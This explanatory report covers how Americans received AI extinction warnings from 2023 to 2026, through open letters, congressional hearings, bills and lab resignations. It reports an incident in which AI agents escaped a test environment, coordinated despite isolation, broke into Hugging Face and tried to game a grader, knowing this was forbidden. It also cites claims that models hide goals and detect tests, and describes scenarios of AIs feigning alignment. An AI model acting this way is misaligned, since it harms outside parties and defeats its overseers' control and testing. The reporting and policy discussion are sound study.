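# How Americans received warnings of human extinction from AI, 2023 to 2026

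## The warnings, from the open letters of 2023 to the resignations of 2026

Since 2023, a growing number of AI researchers, along with the heads of several companies that build AI, have warned the public that the technology could kill most or all of humanity. Their warnings have appeared in open letters, a one-sentence statement, a forecast written as a story, a book, and a September 2026 resignation post on the social network X that drew more than 150 million views. The warnings differ widely in what they predict, how soon they expect it, and what they ask people to do.

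### What the warnings predict

*Existential risk* means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Nuclear war or an engineered disease might also pose such a risk, but in the AI debate the phrase refers to the risk from AI. *Superintelligence* usually means an AI system better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Nobody has built one. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It does not necessarily lead to extinction, but nearly every argument that AI could cause extinction includes it as a step.

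Daniel Kokotajlo gave a short version of the argument to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He had forecast AI progress at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before he resigned and founded a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. He began with the leading companies' plan to automate AI research. AI already writes almost all of their code. If it takes over the rest of the research as well (he guesses a 50% chance of that by the end of 2028), each generation of systems will build the next. The people in charge will then resemble a board of directors over a company staffed entirely by AIs, and they will depend on the AIs to explain what is going on.

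The next step concerns what such systems would try to do. Engineers do not write an AI model's behavior line by line, but run a training process that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the outputs score well. They cannot tell from those numbers what goals, if any, the process has produced. Researchers call the work of giving a system the intended goals *alignment*. Kokotajlo describes this work as closer to psychology than to engineering. He says today's systems sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them, sometimes hide it, and increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so good behavior in a test proves less and less.

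Together, the two could lead people to hand real power to systems whose goals conflict with theirs, and to discover the conflict only when they can no longer take that power back. Extinction would follow if the systems removed people as an obstacle or used up what people need to live. Someone can doubt any step of this argument. Automated research might stall, alignment might turn out to be manageable, and a very clever system might still lack the physical means to do much harm.

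Estimates of the risk vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, which is a broader category than extinction. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, thinks the danger is much smaller than that of nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, gave 10% to 20% but added that any such number is a wild guess.

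A survey from before the public warnings supports him. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers in 2022 how likely AI advances were to cause extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 5%. When the question was limited to people losing control of AI and this causing the same outcome, the typical answer rose to 10%, even though a narrower case cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. The answers therefore look like gut feelings, but many people in the field shared them before any of the famous letters.

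The warnings are about future AI systems. There is less dispute about present ones. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios summarized it, found that they cannot cause humanity to lose control.

### Letters, a scenario and a book, 2023 to 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers included Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. They called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. No leading lab paused. Extinction was only part of the signers' case. They first asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and automate away even fulfilling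 jobs, and then raised the "loss of control of our civilization".

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, followed with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely, signed it, as did Bengio and the heads of the three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement contained no policy, deadline or addressee, so people who would never have agreed on a pause could all sign it.

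The warnings of 2025 were more detailed. In April, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a month-by-month story about a fictional American company that automates its own research while racing a Chinese rival. It has two endings. In one, the race continues, and AI systems that have only pretended to share human goals kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down in time and keeps control. *AI 2027* did not include a program of action.

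In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone, in any country, builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will end up with aims its makers did not choose, and humanity will not survive. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has studied the problem since long before the current AI boom. They want an international treaty to halt the race to build superintelligence, with governments monitoring large collections of AI chips and prepared to use force against a country that violates the treaty. Most of the other people who issued warnings are less certain. Headlines about extinction can refer to a 10% chance or a near certainty, which justify rather different policies.

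In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement about as short as the Center for AI Safety's but much more demanding. Its signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed again, joined by people from well outside the field, such as Steve Bannon, the former adviser to President Trump, and Prince Harry. Unlike a six-month pause, which would expire on its own, the prohibition would last until both conditions were shown to be met.

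### The Hugging Face break-in and the employees' letter, summer 2026

In 2026 the warnings increasingly came from people working at AI companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on June 4 Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause AI development. At the same time, Anthropic disclosed that its model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of its internal code.

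Then, on July 21, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents (models set to work on long tasks by themselves) had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into outside companies. The main target was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let in investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, who worked from the company's records. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 of them joined the attack.

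OpenAI had given the agents a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible because of an unintended flaw. Agents stuck on those looked for a way to trick the automatic grader into passing them. As far as METR could tell, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the grader worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and went ahead anyway.

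METR disclosed the limits of its investigation. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, and the agreed scope excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. However, METR took no payment and reported that the text disclosed any cuts important to its conclusions. The round numbers are estimates, but the overall account is reliable. It is strong evidence that current systems will pursue aims nobody gave them, in large groups, while knowing that this is out of bounds, but much weaker evidence that a system would try to take power from people, since these agents were trying to get a passing grade.

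A week after OpenAI's disclosure, on July 28, employees of the leading labs published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (the *frontier* is the most capable models at a given time). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signers. The signers wrote that automated research might push AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone (text reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

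On September 6, when few people outside the field were paying attention yet, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went a little further and called for "extreme caution" in a blog post. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

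### September 2026

Two days later, on September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He had spent about three years in the field, most of it at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", and that some executives who sounded measured in the press admitted to fear in private.

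Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed no rival would be as careful as they were and that they therefore had to get there first. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake. He also held that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. He asked other lab researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". He had less to offer everyone else, and Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that he had not said what the public was supposed to do.

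Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by resigning after four months, because employees receive it after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in the interview reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still holds equity in OpenAI, so that defense applies to only one of the two companies he criticized. He also said in the interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he feared what the race would make it do later, as models became harder to monitor.

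An anonymous critic would have had trouble reaching 150 million views, and Coxon might have too if his former colleagues had not publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied, "Jacob is correct here". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger's personal estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade was more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and was also writing in a personal capacity, added that extinction or something as bad "could happen in the next few years", and that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Nolan reported that Marks said the work continued because of commercial pressure and fear of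 less responsible competitors.

Support from outside Anthropic followed within two days. Paul Christiano, who had led safety work at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had long expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit to reduce it. Hinton told the BBC that it was "not unreasonable" to put the risk of human extinction from AI over the next ten years at 10%, according to Constantin's *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026).

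These statements are easy to confuse. Coxon described what his colleagues believed *could* happen by 2030 and gave no probability. Hubinger and Hinton gave probabilities over ten years, and their estimates were about the same. Christiano spoke of losing control in the very near term and said mass death could follow. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members of Congress had called for action by the end of that week. By then, President Trump had told reporters that he had no concerns about extinction and worried about losing to China.

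The company heads spoke on Saturday, September 12. At 10 a.m. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had done little damage only because they were not more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with worse to come as the systems grew stronger.

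Amodei had thought the 2023 idea of a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Current models, he argued, are a gold mine for that research, and an extra year or two spent on it could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three parts:

- Outside evaluators get employee-like access to each leading company, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did.
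- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with governments helping where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists his options from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then testing before release, then a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

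He said that pacing did not mean halting, and that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recorded when each reply came. Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Berkowitz called this a shock from a man who had stayed out of industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and promised outside evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct and the details needed work. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all signed the sentence about extinction in May 2023, so their belief in the danger was already known, but they had not publicly agreed before that development should go more slowly.

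They did not say how much more slowly. At the end of the month, Kokotajlo told the senators that the companies had not yet meaningfully slowed down. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development. He suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%, a change outsiders could measure, and asked the government to step in.

| Date | Who | Claim or request |
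|---|---|---|
| March 22, 2023 | Future of Life Institute; Musk, Bengio, Wozniak and others | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| May 30, 2023 | Center for AI Safety; Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and others | Make reducing the risk of extinction a global priority |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and co-authors, *AI 2027* | Forecast of automated AI research, with extinction in one of two endings |
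| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Halt the race to superintelligence by international treaty |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute; Hinton, Bengio, Bannon and others | Prohibit superintelligence until science and the public support it |
| June 4, 2026 | Anthropic | Create a globally coordinated pause mechanism |
| July 28, 2026 | More than 1,200 lab employees, "Pacing the Frontier" | US support for developing the tools to slow AI down |
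| September 8, 2026 | Coxon, on leaving Anthropic | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade; lab researchers should call for different conditions |
| September 8–10, 2026 | Hubinger, Marks, Christiano, Hinton | Support for Coxon's warning; Hubinger puts extinction at more than 10% within a decade |
| September 12, 2026 | Amodei, with Musk, Altman and Hassabis agreeing | Slow the improvement of the most capable models |

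## Lawmakers who took the warnings seriously, 2023 to August 2026

Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, two weeks before he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Over the next three years, some members of Congress from both parties argued that the government should act on such warnings. The most persistent were Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who in 2023 led the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law.

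### The argument for acting early

It mattered a lot to these members that the people issuing the warnings were building the technology. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation, according to the transcript of the May hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Blumenthal also said in July that the talk of extinction came from "experts who know firsthand the potential for harm", according to the committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024).

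They also worried about harm that nobody could undo. Product safety law mostly works after something has gone wrong, when regulators order recalls and injured customers sue. Recalls and lawsuits don't help much once someone has released a pandemic virus designed with AI, or once people can no longer switch an AI system off. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the senators in July that systems posing dangers on this scale had to be tested before release.

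These lawmakers did not want to wait for proof, because they thought Congress had made that mistake with social media. Blumenthal said Congress had "failed to meet the moment" then, and should act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real". Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said Congress must not be as late again, because AI's consequences would be orders of magnitude larger.

This is a good argument for tests and inspections, which cost fairly little if the warnings are wrong. It gives less support to expensive measures, because it offers no way to tell which warnings deserve them. The comparison with social media is also weaker than the members seemed to think, because parents could describe what had already happened to their children, and human extinction has no precedent. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, raised the opposite worry in May. He asked the witnesses to assume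 that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might rush to act anyway and damage it.

### Altman's worst fear, May 2023

Altman appeared with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims. Blumenthal began by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then listed harms that AI had already caused, such as disinformation, housing discrimination and impersonation fraud, and said that perhaps "the biggest nightmare" was the loss of millions of jobs.

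When the questions began, Blumenthal read Altman a line from a 2015 post on Altman's blog, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," he said, and he asked Altman what his own biggest nightmare was.

Blumenthal's suggestion that the line referred to job losses cannot be right, because Altman's blog post was about machines that might destroy humanity. But Blumenthal offered it as a guess and followed it with an open question, which Altman could have used to correct him. Altman talked about jobs instead. He said that GPT-4 was a tool and not a creature, that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, and that the jobs of the future would be better. Montgomery then described IBM's training programs.

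Marcus brought the subject back, although he thought human-level AI might be 50 years away. He told the senators that he did not believe employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He did not say how or mention extinction. Altman had written the warning that a senator seemed to misunderstand, but he twice passed up the chance to explain it.

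Kennedy came closest to the subject. He asked the witnesses to suppose that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might, on purpose or by accident, use AI to "kill all of us", and to name two or three reforms in plain English. Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs. Altman wanted an agency to license the most capable systems, independent audits, and tests that a model must pass before release. One of his examples was a test for loss of control, which would check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Kennedy did not take it up. People were the culprits in Kennedy's scenario, and he went on to ask who could run the agency and how much money Altman made.

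Thirteen senators attended, and most of them raised other concerns. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about songwriters whose work had been used as training data. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had asked ChatGPT for a post about long lines at a polling place and got one that sent voters to a made-up address. Late in the hearing, Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman said it was appropriate to have focused mostly on current risks, but asked the senators to make time for more capable systems too. Hawley then read out the harms he had noted: lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinions, and the degradation of elections. He asked, "Did I miss anything?" and moved on to the pause letter without waiting for an answer.

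The letter was the first famous warning, but nobody took up its main request, a pause, including senators who were among the most willing to regulate AI. Marcus had signed it, but "spiritually, not literally", and he mainly wanted to hold back mass releases until someone outside the company had reviewed them. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start within six months, but he preferred safety standards to a pause of fixed length. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said "Nobody's pausing," and Blumenthal warned that adversaries were moving ahead.

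They were much more open to a new agency. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license. Altman and Marcus agreed with him, and Altman accepted that the agency should be able to revoke a license. Montgomery preferred to rely on existing regulators and to write rules for particular uses of AI. Hawley doubted that an agency would work because he thought agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee. He suggested letting people sue AI companies in federal court.

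Lawsuits fit the harms on Senator Hawley's list quite well, because a voter misled by a chatbot or a patient given bad medical advice can take the company to court. After extinction, no one would be left to sue. Hawley's office summarized the hearing for the public in *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), under the headings of election integrity and company liability.

### Three scientists in July 2023

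The witnesses on July 25 were far more explicit. Amodei said that bias, privacy violations and misinformation were already here, that the misuse of AI for science and engineering would come next, and that in the long term autonomous models might threaten humanity itself. He spent most of his opening statement on misuse. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. He said some of the steps required expertise that was not in textbooks or on Google, and that the models of the day could supply part of it, though incompletely and unreliably. If the trend continued, he expected a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two or three years. He thought truly autonomous models would take longer, but perhaps not much longer.

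Yoshua Bengio told the senators that he and many other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but now believed it could be a few years or a few decades away. He asked for licensing, far more safety research, and work on defenses against "rogue" AIs that might appear despite the rules. He estimated, without showing his calculation, that the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely.

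Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said he had spent a decade working on how humans could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Russell compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to aliens who had emailed to announce their arrival. He wanted a mandatory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and forced recalls of systems that break the rules. Because a recall could put a company out of business, Russell thought the threat of one would give companies a reason to understand what they were selling.

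Blumenthal's view had clearly changed since May. He still counted the effect on jobs among the worst nightmares, but he no longer treated it as the real meaning of extinction. In his opening statement he spoke of "potentially even human extinction" and said the country needed a regulatory agency that would also fund research on countermeasures to "autonomous, out-of-control scenarios". Later he imagined an AI that decided on its own to develop a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply. He asked whether the law should require "safety brakes" to stop a model that spreads like a virus, and Amodei said that made a lot of sense.

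Blumenthal's colleagues spoke mostly about concerns other than extinction. Hawley told the witnesses that his priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security, and that the "true nightmare" was AI in the hands of one, two or three corporations and a few governments. He asked Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, about chips and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and about workers in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual material for ChatGPT for an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. Klobuchar asked about fake campaign videos, and about grandmothers who empty their bank accounts after a call in a granddaughter's cloned voice. Blackburn described how the singer Martina McBride had to refresh a Spotify country playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman. Even Blumenthal's first question was about threats to the 2024 election.

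Only five senators are listed as present, compared with 13 in May. Travel may explain much of the drop, since Blumenthal said many members were flying back to Washington that day.

The senators' offices followed the same pattern in their summaries. Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), highlighted supply chains, offshored jobs and Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms. Senator Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, opened with his line about what AI will do "if we don't do something to control it", then turned first to election security.

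Some people who wanted Congress to worry about extinction were still pleased with the hearing. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, commends both witnesses and members for a substantive discussion of existential risks. That seems fair for Blumenthal's part of the hearing. A warning about extinction can still have an effect when a senator turns it into a question about elections or fraud, provided the remedy also applies to extinction. Amodei argued at the end that one system of tests could be the basis for addressing many concerns, from misinformation now to models that replicate themselves later. Testing before release meets that condition, but a label on a campaign video does nothing about a system that escapes control.

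### What local officials expected

Local officials were growing more worried too. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials of counties, towns and cities with more than 1,000 residents. They received 524 complete responses in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 504 in May and June 2023, around the time Altman testified and the extinction statement appeared. The respondents came from random samples, and 57% of them were Republicans.

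Support for government regulation of AI among the officials rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. It went from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall impact up to the year 2100. The share expecting good effects fell from 37% to 22%, while the share expecting bad ones rose from 35% to 55%.

Pooling both years, Hatz and colleagues also asked what AI would do between 2025 and 2050:

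| Expected effect of AI, 2025 to 2050 | Share of local officials |
|---|---|
| More surveillance | 83% |
| More misinformation | 69% |
| Weaker data security | 64% |
| More political polarization | 59% |
| Higher probability of a great power war | 56% |
| Weaker US democracy | 53% |
| Fewer jobs in their community | 48% |

The 17 effects on the questionnaire did not include extinction, so the survey cannot show how many of these officials feared it. It does show that support for regulation could grow quickly among Republicans as well as Democrats, but not why. Hatz and colleagues point to ChatGPT but do not rule out other causes, and the two waves questioned different samples. Most of the officials did not expect to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, and just over half said they did not know enough to do so.

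### The doomsday forum, December 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums" in the fall of 2023 with Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. Axios (2023) described them as closed-door sessions meant to prepare legislation for 2024. The eighth, on December 6, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The agenda in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023) gave the first hour to the long-term risks and the second to possible solutions.

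*Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists Bengio, a biosecurity executive, and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the participants. The written statements differed widely. Bourgon (2023), who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI systems, and that the regulatory approach of the past fifty years would not work on them. Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, traced most doomsday scenarios to speculation about a "God-like" AI in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* and called the claim that developers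 are playing God misleading.

Attendees told the Washington Examiner (*‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*) that the panel had split between people convinced of an existential threat and people who doubted that an AI capable of posing one would exist any time soon. Young, an Indiana Republican, said that there were many gradations of risk and that Congress needed a vocabulary for them and a way to measure them.

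Schumer said in his summary of the forum, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), that AI posed both immediate and long-term risks. He also said that competition among open-source developers could be a powerful aid to safety if the leading companies built their models in a more modular way. Anyone can download and modify an open-source model. But in July Bengio had told Blumenthal that releasing dangerous models this way would open the door to "all the bad actors", and had quoted Geoffrey Hinton asking whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs.

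Still, for the first time, the Senate's most powerful member had set aside a morning for the extinction warning and put the word "doomsday" in the forum's title. The afternoon forum was about national security.

### Former insiders and the China committee

Blumenthal and Hawley returned to the subject on September 17, 2024, with witnesses who had left the big companies and could speak more freely than Altman had. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told them that the public had not grasped how serious the leading companies were about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. She said many of the people working on it thought the result could be anything from extreme disruption to literal human extinction. William Saunders, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, thought AGI might come in as little as three years and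 said nobody knew how to make sure it would be safe and under control.

The other two witnesses focused more on the present. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, called voluntary self-regulation a myth and talked about deepfakes and elections. Margaret Mitchell, who had led AI ethics research at Google, wanted companies to work out who would use a system, and whom it might hurt, before building it. Still, Toner had told the subcommittee plainly what Altman had left unsaid there 16 months earlier.

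House members heard the warning at a hearing about competition with China. The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held the hearing, called "Algorithms and Authoritarians", on June 25, 2025, seven weeks after a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on how to win the AI race. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the House members that the United States needed to win the race, but that winning would not be enough if the technology was unsafe. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, distinguished the commercial and military contest, which he wanted America to win, from a race to superintelligence, which he said could leave neither country in control.

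Several committee members raised concerns about AI safety. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, said neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe, and announced he was working on an "AGI Safety Act".

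For some members of a committee that exists to counter China, the rivalry seems to have made the extinction warning easier to take seriously. They could see why a Chinese system that its makers did not control would threaten Americans, which made it easy to ask whether American systems could pose the same threat.

### From the hearings to the bills

| Date | Proposal | Main measures | Dangers it names |
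|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Licenses from an independent body for powerful general-purpose models and high-risk uses; a right to sue | Privacy and civil rights violations, deepfakes, election interference, harm to children, transfers of AI to China and Russia |
| April 2024 | Romney group's framework | Federal oversight of the largest models, from the purchase of chips to release | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks |
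| May 2024 | Senate roadmap | $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense; further work by committees | Mainly jobs, elections, privacy and national security, with AGI as a question for study |
| September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Mandatory federal testing of the most advanced systems before release | Loss of control, weapons, attacks on infrastructure, lost jobs and civil liberties |

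Blumenthal and Hawley's first joint AI bill, in June 2023, would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability in lawsuits over what their users post. Their framework, a one-page outline, followed in September. Its strongest element was a licensing body, which Altman, Bengio and Russell had all asked for because future systems might cause a catastrophe. But most of the harms the framework listed were different ones that concerned Hawley.

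By contrast, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and three colleagues, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed a framework that deliberately left out jobs, bias and deepfakes and covered only dangers that could kill on a very large scale. Companies would have to report large purchases of AI chips, disclose the training of very large models and get a license before releasing them. But the four weapons-related dangers on the framework's list all involve people using AI to attack other people, which was Amodei's middle category from July 2023. The list did not include his last category, an AI that acts on its own. The group turned the framework into a bill in December 2024, but it expired two weeks later, when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

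The roadmap was the official outcome of Schumer's forums, in which more than 150 experts had taken part, by the Senate AI Working Group's count. Its most concrete figure was for spending on AI research. On the doomsday question, it asked Senate committees to define AGI, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and develop a policy on that basis. Young had asked for roughly this in December. It is a reasonable first step if AGI is decades away, but some of the forum's participants thought it might be only a few years away.

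The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025, went much further. It would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced AI systems, and a company that released one without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" and lists it among the things to test for, along with "scheming", in which an AI system deceives the people overseeing it. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and consider what the government should do if a system approached superintelligence, including nationalizing it.

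Hawley left extinction off his list in May 2023 and preferred lawsuits to agencies. Two years later he was the lead sponsor of a bill that would require companies to submit to federal testing for loss of control. When he announced it, however, he said Congress must not let national security, civil liberties and labor protections come second to AI.

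## The charge that the warnings are hype that serves the companies

Blumenthal trusted the warnings partly because they came from the people who built AI, but other Americans distrusted them for the same reason. In June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the best-known attack on the warnings, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He said he wrote the 7,000-word essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

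Andreessen and later critics make three claims, often together. The first is that talk of extinction is marketing, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful. The second is that it is a bid for *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules that should restrain them, often to keep out competitors. The third is that the people issuing the warnings are sincere but wrong about the technology. Only the third claim is about AI itself rather than motives. It does not fit well with the first, since an executive who exaggerates a danger to sell a product is not sincerely mistaken about it.

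### Fear as marketing

Andreessen borrowed the marketing argument from the mathematician John von Neumann, who is supposed to have said of Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Inventors who say their invention may destroy the world also imply that it is very important, without seeming to boast. Andreessen told readers to ignore what the builders of AI said and watch what they did, which was to keep building.

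This kind of marketing would be aimed at investors and recruits more than customers. A company about to build something comparable to nuclear weapons is worth far more than one that sells a writing assistant. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a text generator, is a precedent. In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would not release the full version because people might misuse it, and the announcement got much more press than the model probably would have. OpenAI released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

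The warnings are older than the companies. Turing gave his in 1951. In 1965 his former colleague I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Altman wrote the line about the greatest threat to humanity's existence that Blumenthal later read to him. Marketing therefore cannot explain where the idea came from, although it could explain why an executive repeats it in front of investors.

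The charge of hype is also hard to reconcile with Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023. When asked about his worst nightmare, he talked about jobs, which would be an unlikely answer from an executive who used extinction to advertise.

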